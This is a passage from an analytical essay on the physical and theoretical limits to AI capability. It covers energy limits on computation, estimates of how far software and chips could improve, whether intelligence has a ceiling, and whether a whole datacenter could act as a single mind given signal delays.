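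Cannell wanted to know how fast AI could improve after it matched the brain. If the brain is close to the limit, so is any hardware that equals it, and an AI that redesigned its own chips would soon stop making gains. He also argues that the brain is slow because speed takes energy. Running the same circuits a thousand times faster would take a thousand times the power, about 10 kilowatts.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) objects that each of these energy requirements comes from a particular way of building a computer. A reliable bit needs more energy to hold its state, but a computer could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Digital circuits could in principle do an 8-bit multiplication for less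 than 0.32 electronvolts, thousands of times less than Cannell's estimate for a synapse. If nobody could build a better computer than the brain, the obstacle would be engineering rather than thermodynamics, and future engineers may find a way around it.

Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and accepted that he should have said so every time. With that qualification, he and Yudkowsky can both be roughly right. On the central estimate, the brain is about six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit, but only about 20 times below the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated for CMOS, once we convert their figure to 8-bit numbers. The physicist Jess Riedel also thinks it very unlikely that the brain is near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). He points out that some biological systems use billions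 of molecules to communicate about 5 bits.

Cannell's conclusion about AI is less well supported than his physics. He calculates the minimum energy needed for the brain's own operations, so his method can't show whether a better algorithm would make most of them unnecessary. A commenter on his essay added that energy efficiency may not be what matters. Aeroplanes are less efficient than birds, but their fuel is cheap and they cross the Atlantic faster. Cannell himself estimates that a brain-sized AI would need about 1 kilowatt, which would cost some $2,000 a year. That is far less than a researcher's salary, so an AI company could use 50 times as much energy as a brain does and still save money.

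### What one gigawatt could run

A gigawatt would power 50 million brains at 20 watts each, which happens to be the population of Amodei's imagined country. A whole person uses 100 watts, so the same power would support only 10 million people. The table shows how many brain equivalents a gigawatt would run on other hardware, if matching a brain takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

| Hardware | FLOP/J | Operations per second from 1 GW | Brain equivalents |
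|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million |
| Human brains | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 50 million |
| Best possible CMOS chips, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 billion |
| Landauer's limit | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 30 trillion |

The first row is a high estimate because it uses Forethought's round number and assumes that all the power goes to arithmetic. Abilene's chips, at 824 megawatts, are enough for only about 1 million brains. Much of the difference comes from the equipment around the chips and from the longer numbers that the H100 standard assumes.

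Across Carlsmith's range, every row except the second could be up to 100 times higher or lower. The last row would still be at least 300 billion, dozens of times the number of people alive. Landauer's limit would therefore allow one site to match the computing power of all human brains, if engineers can get anywhere near that limit.

Landauer's limit also gives an upper bound on how much irreversible computing a brain can do on 20 watts, about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Professor Kaplan compares this kind of bound to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. It is true but very loose, though he finds it useful against the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

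### The outermost limits

Reversible computers could get below Landauer's limit, but they couldn't compute infinitely fast. In quantum mechanics, the faster a system changes from one distinguishable state to another, the more energy it needs. In 1962 Hans Bremermann used this to derive a maximum rate of computation for any isolated system, which *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) lists among the physical constraints on computation. If all of a computer's mass counts as energy, by E = mc<sup>2</sup>, the maximum for each kilogram is c<sup>2</sup>/h (h is Planck's constant), or about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second.

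The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limit more carefully in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He notes that critics had accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, and he uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin instead. According to that theorem, a system with average energy E can take at most

4E / h

steps per second. For one kilogram, that makes 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup>, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. The total is the same whether the energy goes to a few fast components or many slow ones.

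Jacob Bekenstein's bound on memory says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. Lloyd's estimate for his one-kilogram computer is far lower, about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, because he counts the states its matter and radiation could actually be in. An H100 has about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits of memory.

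Nobody could build Lloyd's computer with known technology. To use all of its energy, it would have to convert its mass into radiation at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about the sun's total output.

Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It has about 10<sup>25</sup> nuclei, each of which could perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, for a total of 10<sup>40</sup>. But if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, this computer would need 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts, well over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could work only if nearly all of its operations were reversible.

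The limits of Bremermann, Bekenstein and Lloyd cap how fast a kilogram of matter can compute and how much it can store. They don't matter for any datacenter now in prospect, because a real site would run out of electricity, cooling and money at a tiny fraction of those levels.

### Forethought's estimate, term by term

Forethought adds up everything that could raise effective compute before it reaches physical limits. It calls the work a rough research note, and leaves out regulation, cost and diminishing returns.

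| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | How Forethought gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | comparison with human learning, plus room to improve on it |
| Chip technology | about 6 | from 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J to Landauer's limit |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, and 3,000 times the energy |
| Chip production in space | 9 more | all the energy of the sun |

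The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole sun. Only the first two terms apply to a single site with a fixed electricity supply, because the others come from building more sites.

The chip term is the best supported, but present technology can provide only about two of its six orders of magnitude. The rest require a new kind of chip. Reversible computing could raise the term above six orders of magnitude.

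For production, Forethought estimates that AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 10 to 30%. Some of that growth has already happened, since the sites that Epoch tracks probably draw about 0.4%, judging by their computing capacity. The factor of 3,000 is a much bigger assumption. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and 3,000 times that would be around a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. This is physically possible, but solar panels would have to cover much of the Earth's surface.

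### Testing the software term

If computing stays on Earth, the software term is the largest, and it has the weakest basis. Forethought starts from the estimate that a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations while growing up, which is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for some 30 years. It extrapolates from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to assume that training GPT-6 would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations. By these figures, people learn with 100,000 times less computation, so if an operation is equally useful in a brain and in AI training, software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

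Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain isn't the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear is nothing new, and their brains had to be made of living cells. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but nobody has measured how much. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint, 12.

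The figure of 10<sup>29</sup> operations for GPT-6 now looks too high. Colossus 2 would need about two years at full speed to perform that many. In a 100-day training run at 40% of full speed, it could perform about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. Using this lower figure would reduce the gap between the model and a person from 5 orders of magnitude to 3.7.

The human figure could be wrong by more than that. Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a childhood and youth. The software term could range from about 6 orders of magnitude, under the least favourable combination of assumptions, to about 17 under the most favourable.

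The comparison also leaves out the head start that evolution gives a baby's brain. Leaving it out is fair when looking for a physical limit, because a developer who knew the right starting structure could copy it into every model. But the comparison doesn't measure how much work it would take to find that structure, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

The upper half of the range is hard to believe. If software improved by 12 orders of magnitude, a developer could train Forethought's GPT-6 with 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would take a single H100 less than two minutes. With 15 orders of magnitude, training would take a tenth of a second. In that time, a model with a billion weights could process only about 17,000 tokens with today's methods, less than a short book. No law of physics rules this out, but the model would need to have nearly all its knowledge before training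 began.

Even if training could become that much more efficient, running a model could not. At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens per second, GPT-5 needs 1 to 5 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by 10<sup>12</sup> would leave one to five operations to produce all 8 tokens. Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude therefore can't be used to estimate how many more workers a datacenter could run. Better software could produce a much more capable model from the same training budget, but each copy would still need substantial computation for every token.

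## Whether intelligence itself has an upper bound

Physics allows computing to grow by many orders of magnitude, but AI gains little from that unless more computing keeps producing more intelligence. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. If Altman is right, intelligence has no ceiling, but each equal step up requires ten times the resources of the last. The 6.5 orders of magnitude between today's chips and Landauer's limit would allow six and a half such steps.

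Adding computing power alone hasn't always helped. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test in 2018 and 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule changing a grid of coloured squares, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* reports that developers scaled up their basic language models about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, while the models' scores on the test rose only from 0 to around 10%. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $20,000. More computing did help once developers had found a way to use it, though spending about a hundred times as much added only 12 percentage points.

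Better methods then improved results far more than extra spending had. By mid-2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

### Chollet's optimality bound

Chollet thinks intelligence has an upper bound. In a post quoted in Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, instead of making a tower taller, which could go on for ever. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvements are marginal.

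*Deep Learning with Python* defines intelligence as the conversion ratio between the relevant information a learner has, whether innate or from experience, and the range of new situations it can then handle. Someone who learns to drive in 10 hours is more intelligent in this sense than someone with the same background who needs 100 hours to drive equally well. Skill at a fixed task doesn't count as intelligence, because a developer can increase it by supplying more data.

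The ratio must have a maximum, since any set of data, like the hundred coin flips, contains a limited amount of information. A learner that already extracts 80% of the useful information in its data can improve by at most a quarter.

Chollet doesn't say in the quoted lines how close people are to the maximum. Towell takes him to mean that they are already close, and that people can get most of machines' advantages in speed and memory from tools. But nobody has measured the distance. Chollet's formal definition of intelligence depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can calculate. In earlier work, he wrote that there was no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper bound.

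Today's models do badly by this ratio. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that developers train frontier models on at least 50,000 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by adulthood. In the later stages of training, a model may attempt the same exercise hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do it once or twice.

Yet models trained this way have solved mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve. Developers made up for the poor conversion ratio with data and computing. Chollet could reply that these results demonstrate skill, not intelligence, which is consistent with his definition. But then his bound on intelligence doesn't limit what a datacenter can discover, even if humans are close to that bound.

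### The best possible learner

Towell identifies the perfectly round ball with Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the early 1960s. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. The method considers every computer program that could print such a sequence and gives a program of L bits a weight of

2<sup>−L</sup>

so each extra bit halves the weight. After each new symbol, it discards the programs that got it wrong, and the rest vote on the next symbol according to their weights. After 01010101, for example, the program "repeat 01" is still in the running. So is "print 01010101, then only 1s", but if that program is 10 bits longer, its vote counts for 1,024 times less.

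This method can make only a limited number of mistakes. In a suitable programming language, the weights add up to at most 1. Each time the vote is wrong, the method discards programs holding at least half of the remaining weight, so after M mistakes at most 2<sup>−M</sup> is left. The program that generates the sequence is never discarded. If it is L bits long, its weight is 2<sup>−L</sup>, so M can't exceed L. For example, if a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

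No predictor can guarantee much better performance. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 1,000 symbols on which every guess is wrong, and a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits can print that sequence.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, considers every possible course of action, uses the weighted programs to predict how much reward each would bring, and chooses the best. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a matching measure:

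intelligence = sum over all environments of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights again add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1, and intelligence on this definition has an upper bound. AIXI has the highest score by construction.

No computer can reach that bound, however. To run the vote exactly, it would have to determine which programs will eventually print another symbol, and no program can do that in every case. A computer can get closer by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close it is. The computation required also grows very quickly. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> possible programs of 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text. Even if Colossus 2 could test one program with each operation, it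 would need 27 years to test them all, and twice as long for programs one bit longer.

The ideal also depends on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The lengths differ by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, but a 10,000-bit translator could mean thousands of extra mistakes. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language, AIXI will stick to almost any fixed behaviour because it expects permanent punishment for trying anything else. The ideal is therefore optimal only under certain assumptions about what the world is likely to be like.

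Hector Zenil of King's College London and his team have tested language models against a similar ideal. He describes superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, a standard no human meets. On tasks such as predicting and generating short sequences, some newer models did worse than older ones (Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026). The result suggests that models can get better at useful work without getting steadily closer to the ideal.

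### Working memory and the no-free-lunch theorem

Towell agrees that people generalise very well from a few examples, but objects that they can consider only a handful of things at once, traditionally put at seven, plus or minus two. A person can record 500 variables in a notebook but still has to work out how they interact by looking at about seven at a time. There are 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose 7 variables out of 500, and examining one group per second would take 47 million years. According to Towell, even with perfect notes, people cannot see a pattern that appears only in the whole set.

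People can find some patterns that involve hundreds of variables, even with limited working memory. Suppose 500 switches are set at random, except that the number switched on is always even. Any 499 of them look completely random, but someone who goes through all 500 one by one can discover the rule by remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even. The patterns people miss because of limited working memory are those that have no short description and that they can't build up in small steps.

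Towell's main example, protein folding, may be a problem of that kind. A protein is a chain of hundreds or thousands of units, and its shape depends on how they all affect each other. People spent decades trying to predict these shapes with computers and physics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did it far better, and nobody can fully trace how it reaches its predictions. But people designed AlphaFold and trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already determined, so it is equally reasonable to say that people solved the problem with a computer, although they don't understand the solution the way they understand a theory.

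Towell also relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in its best-known form in 1997. Every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each counted equally. For example, of all possible binary sequences that start with 111, half continue with 1 and half with 0. A learner that expects the pattern to continue will be right as often as one that expects it to break, and a longer sequence doesn't help either.

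The theorem shows that a learner can't succeed without assumptions. Solomonoff's method assumes that simple patterns are more likely, and evolution gave people assumptions about such things as solid objects and other people's intentions. Towell concludes that human intelligence is close to optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced.

But the theorem doesn't show that people do badly on any problem that occurs in practice. Almost all the sequences it averages over are noise. Fewer than one in a million sequences of 1,000 symbols have a description more than 20 symbols shorter than the sequence itself. Nature is much more regular, so one method can be better than another at physics, biology and engineering together, and be worse only at predicting noise that nobody wants to predict. Towell's case therefore has to rest on examples like protein folding rather than on the theorem.

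Chollet had drawn a different conclusion from the same theorem, citing it in a 2017 essay as proof that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). His argument has the same weakness, because a machine can be much better than people at the problems people care about without being the best at every conceivable problem.

A machine can also combine several sets of assumptions. Suppose an operator runs ten learners with different assumptions, takes a majority vote, and drops every learner that makes a mistake. If one of the ten is always right, the vote can be wrong at most three times, because each wrong vote removes at least half of the remaining learners. This takes ten times the computing of a single learner, which a datacenter can provide but a single brain can't.

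### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks that people can already understand anything that can be understood. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he starts from the fact that a brain, like a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so its hardware can limit only its speed or memory. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

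Deutsch then considers whether some concepts might still be out of reach, as quantum mechanics is for apes. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks this is possible. Deutsch replies that any special organ an alien or an AI had for such concepts would itself be a computer, exchanging signals with the rest of the mind. An artificial device could calculate the same signals and supply them to a human brain. By this argument, a human and a general AI can have the same range of thoughts. Deutsch concedes that speed matters for some problems. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, has cases that nobody could solve within the age of the universe.

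Patel objected that people don't seem equally capable of understanding things. In one survey, between 21 and 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they first acquired the culture and habits of thought it depends on. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to study. Patel pointed out that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests the difference is at least partly in the hardware. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait that researchers haven't identified.

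Deutsch's explanation of the twins looks strained, because different families would have to respond to the same unknown trait in the same way. But even if Patel is right about IQ, that doesn't refute the main argument, which is about what a brain could do with unlimited time and extra memory.

The more serious problem is that no brain has unlimited time or memory. Anyone can follow a computer program by hand, one instruction at a time, without learning what it is for. To understand it, they have to keep enough of it in mind to see how the parts fit together. If a person's brain were joined to a machine a thousand times its size, the combination might understand a great deal, but most of the understanding would be in the machine. The person might still be unable to explain it to anyone without the attachment.

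Differences in speed alone can put an idea out of reach in practice. At five seconds a line, a mathematician working full-time would take 12 years to read the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and could read about three such proofs in a career. A set of programs can check one far sooner.

When a proof is too long for a person to follow, people usually look for a shorter one or a concept that makes the long one unnecessary, and Deutsch is right that nothing prevents them from trying. But logicians have proved that some theorems have no short proofs. If a useful theorem is among them, a machine could know why it is true even though no unaided person ever would.

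### Tasks with a ceiling

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts on a 64-square board is a draw if both players play perfectly. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. As in noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do better than a perfect player only by exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes more often.

A program's results against human opponents level off long before the program stops improving, so a human who loses every game can't tell from the results how much better the program is. In chess, the rating system predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will get about 91% of the total score, rising to 99% at 800 points and 99.9% at 1,200.

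Chaotic systems, such as the weather, limit prediction in a different way, because small errors keep doubling. If they double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and extending it by a year would take measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more accurate. Better measurements may help weather forecasts even less than this, because the smallest errors in the atmosphere grow fastest. But people often want to control such a system or protect themselves from it rather than predict it, and an engineer can build a dam without knowing the date of the next flood.

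The obvious way to solve many puzzles is to try every combination, which takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps for n yes-or-no choices. Each additional choice doubles the work, so a million times as much computing allows only 20 more choices. The 3-million-fold improvement between today's chips and Landauer's limit would allow 21 or 22 more. If each combination took one operation, a datacenter with Colossus 2's computing power could try about 4.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> in a year, enough for 95 choices.

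These numbers describe the worst case, which may have little to do with the problems people want to solve. In theory, the fastest known methods that always find the shortest travelling-salesman route become hopelessly slow at around a hundred cities. But in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. They used regularities in that problem to rule out nearly all routes without examining them. For puzzles like this, a cleverer method can help far more than a million times the hardware. Nobody has proved that a fast method for all such puzzles is impossible, though most experts doubt that one exists.

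For some problems, no method works in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. This limit applies to every program, including a superintelligence running on a computer.

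Even with this limit, a better mind could make progress for a long time, because many individual cases can be settled. Researchers study tiny idealised computers with a fixed number of internal states, and ask which of them ever stop. In 2024 an online group settled every case with five states, and proved that the longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case is still unsolved. There is a 745-state machine whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle (if they are consistent), but nobody knows the fewest states such a machine can have.

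### Forecasting, persuasion and unfamiliar puzzles

Some commentators think AI is already running into diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* discusses the hypothesis that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, because AI has become very capable but daily life and productivity have changed little. It quotes Clifford Sosin, who suggests that readers talk to a leading model for an hour, compare it with their ten smartest friends, and notice that superintelligence has turned out to be "kind of incremental". But slow change in the economy could equally result from regulation, laboratory work and habits. An hour's conversation is also a poor test, because a person may not be able to tell a good answer from a brilliant one.

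A prediction about a specific task is easier to check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made two in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that people are already close to the limit in some fields because the remaining error comes from chance. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, particularly if they worked in teams with simple tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

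Recent evidence suggests that expert humans are not near the upper limit of persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. If AI raised nearly three times as much under the same conditions, the canvassers can't have been raising much more than a third of what was possible.

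Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about their exact claim. Donating costs money, but donors may be glad they gave, so it isn't clearly against their interests. Persuading someone to hand over a password or vote for a policy that would ruin them may be much harder, for AI as well as for people.

In forecasting, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament for predicting world events, in 2026. This is evidence that AI can outperform skilled people, but it reveals little about the size of the lead. Forecasters are often scored by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If the event really has a probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

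p × (1 − p) + (q − p)<sup>2</sup>

Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, while one who says 80% expects 0.22. Given enough questions, the perfect forecaster will win, but the difference is small because most of the error comes from chance. An AI could therefore win the tournament even if the best people were close to the ceiling, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. It would have to beat teams of trained forecasters by a clear margin to refute them.

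The ceiling isn't fixed, because p depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has read every local newspaper might learn that the event is 95% likely instead of 70%, which lowers the best expected score from 0.21 to about 0.05. Millions of instances could read much more of this material than any team of people, at least for events that leave traces in public documents.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, was meant to measure something people clearly did better than AI. It gives the player small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods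 for managing the model's context.

The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and better management of its context raised the score by 37 percentage points. In Deutsch's terms that is only a difference in memory, but it determined whether the model solved a large part of the test.

The scores don't show how Astra compares with people on Chollet's ratio, because its developers trained it on vastly more data than any human sees. They also can't show whether Astra is above human level, since people already solve every game. But within six months AI closed most of a gap that had looked fundamental, and Towell's remark that AI scores well below people on ARC puzzles is out of date.

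### Whether there is one scale at all

To say that intelligence has an upper bound is to assume that it can be measured on a single scale. This assumption has some basis in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general ability, the g-factor, that influences performance on all of them (*On a measure of intelligence*, 2024). But people have similar brains, and the correlation may not hold for minds built differently. A language model that scores high on an IQ test can't necessarily do everything a person with the same score can do.

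Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No finite being can achieve every goal in every environment. People, for example, are helpless in the deep sea and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Combining all these abilities into one number requires choosing which tasks to include and how much each should count, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that every such choice is arbitrary.

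Which of two systems ranks as more intelligent can depend on how subjects are weighted. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning experiments, and another scores 60 in both. If the subjects count equally, the first system leads by 65 to 60. If planning counts twice as much as mathematics, the second leads by 60 to about 57. Legg and Hutter's measure uses weights based on program lengths instead of weights chosen by hand, but those lengths depend on the programming language.

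Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. They warn that a silly mistake doesn't prove a system lacks intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people do, and that an excellent score on one test doesn't prove broad ability. They also think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from a brain. This last claim is less certain, as Noahpinion observes that the remaining human advantages tend to disappear almost as quickly as anyone can identify them.

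Some comparisons are still possible without a single scale. A system that scores 95 in mathematics and 70 in planning experiments is ahead of both systems in the example, whatever weight each subject gets. A future AI could likewise be ahead of people at every task that matters for research without having a single overall level of intelligence.

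## Whether it can all sit in one system

"One system" can mean a single mind, a group of copies that act as one, or a building full of unrelated agents. In a single mind, anything one part works out can affect what every other part does next. One instance of a language model is like this, because each token depends on all the text in view. Copies that act as one share the same weights and a goal, but each has its own context and learns what the others are doing only from messages and shared records. Colossus 2 houses unrelated agents, since it serves both SpaceXAI and its competitor Anthropic.

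### Whether copies amount to one mind

In its reply to Chollet, MIRI writes that it matters little whether a mass of computing is a hundred agents or one, as long as its behaviour looks coherent and goal-directed from outside. If a hundred copies design a drug together, patients get the same drug as if one mind had designed it.

In a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom argues that human organisations waste effort because their members want different things. He expects a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid this. He also imagines a billion copies synchronising their memories periodically, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the past hour.

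The opposing view is that a population of copies has the same coordination problems as any organisation, because many of those problems arise when members know different things, even if they want the same thing. Suppose two copies are both trying to cut a laboratory's electricity bill. One moves the night's work onto the most efficient machine. The other doesn't know this and switches that machine off, so the work fails.

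Synchronising every hour would help less than it seems. A million instances that each write 35 tokens per second produce 126 billion tokens an hour, 126,000 times what fits into a million-token context. Bostrom imagines copies swapping memory files directly, so they wouldn't have to read each other's output, but he notes that this needs a standard format, and nobody can yet merge the contexts of separate instances. The problem is worse for faster copies. At 100 times human speed, an hour between updates is like two and a half working weeks without news from colleagues.

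MIRI's claim is probably right if we assume coherence, which the other side doubts. How much that doubt matters depends on the work. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, notes that a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. When each step depends on the one before, a million copies may be no substitute for one better or faster mind. A datacenter's owner might therefore want to use the whole site as a single mind, but distance then becomes a problem.

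### How far a signal has to travel

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. A signal in a brain takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 10 cm through white matter. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) assumes faster axons and gets 1 millisecond. The last column of the table shows how long light would spend in transit per token if a model had to send signals across the whole distance 320 times for each token.

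| Distance | One-way delay | Compared with crossing a brain | Travel time per token, with 320 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rack, 2 m | 0.01 microseconds | a millionth | 0.003 milliseconds |
| A site, 1 km | 5 microseconds | 1/2,000 | 1.6 milliseconds |
| A continent, 4,000 km | 20 milliseconds | 2 times | 6.4 seconds |
| Half the planet, 20,000 km | 100 milliseconds | 10 times | 32 seconds |

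Chips that share the work of a language model have to exchange results many times per token, so distance can slow them down even though a signal can cross a continent in less than the 29 milliseconds the model takes per token at 35 tokens per second. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and in Erdil's model the chips exchange partial results four times in each layer, or 320 times per token. Each exchange has to finish before the next calculation can start. If the chips were on opposite coasts of the United States, a single token would take more than six seconds, and a workday's 0.8 to 8 million tokens would take between two months and a year and a half.

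Inside a rack, the chips cause more delay than the distance between them. Erdil estimates that a hop between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond, in which light could travel 200 metres through fibre. Communicating with a second machine adds about 10 microseconds, in which light could travel two kilometres through fibre.

### Why a fast mind has to be small

Sandberg measures how closely connected a system is by dividing the time a signal takes to cross it by the time the system needs for one step. For the brain he gets about 1. Distance causes little delay when the ratio is far below 1, but at high ratios the parts spend most of their time waiting for signals from each other.

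The same calculation works for a language model. At 35 tokens per second and 320 exchanges per token, Llama 3 70B makes one exchange about every 90 microseconds. Light travels 18 km through fibre in that time, so the model could be spread over that distance before its parts were as loosely connected as those of a brain. At 750 tokens per second, the speed that Cerebras advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, the limit for a model with the same number of exchanges per token would be about 800 metres, which is smaller than many sites.

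Bostrom's estimate allows a much larger system. It assumes that a signal must make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds. Under that limit, a brain could fill 0.11 cubic metres, a ball about 60 cm across, while an electronic system could be about 1,000 km across, the size of a dwarf planet. But 10 milliseconds is a long time for a language model, which may need a hundred or more exchanges in that time.

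An operator could spread one model over a long distance with far fewer exchanges by putting the first 40 layers in New York and the other 40 in Los Angeles. Each token would then cross the continent once in each direction, which adds 40 milliseconds. The calculation takes 29 milliseconds, so the model would write about 14 tokens per second, still faster than human thought at 8.4. With the two halves on opposite sides of the planet, it would write about 4. A model split across a continent could therefore think at human speed, but not at the 10 or 100 times human speed that Amodei's definition requires. There would also be little reason to split a model this way, since one like Kimi K2.6 fits into one rack.

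Larger models run more slowly even when all their chips are close together. According to Erdil, the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, if the model uses every weight for each token. He cites measurements of Google's PaLM models that fit this well: 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion weights, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. A model 10,000 times as large as the biggest of these would take about 3 seconds per token, about 27 times as long as a person takes. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, and newer chips and models that use only some of their weights for each token would be faster. Still, using a whole site to run one enormous model would sacrifice a lot of speed.

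With models of the present size, a whole datacenter can't be one mind. In Erdil's calculations, GPT-4 would run fastest on a few hundred chips at most, and adding more would slow it down. Abilene has 400,000 chips, so the rest have to run other instances.

Sandberg suggests how a much larger mind might still act as a whole. He estimates that a human-like mind does so only on a scale of hundreds of milliseconds, so at normal speed it could extend over 30,000 km before signal delays slowed it down. At 100 times human speed, that shrinks to 300 km. People can react faster than this because quick, specialised parts of the brain handle most perception and movement, while slower parts intervene when necessary. A larger mind could add further levels, each slower than the one below. A datacenter in which fast agents do the work and slower ones coordinate them would have much the same structure, and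 it isn't clear whether it should count as one mind or as an organisation.

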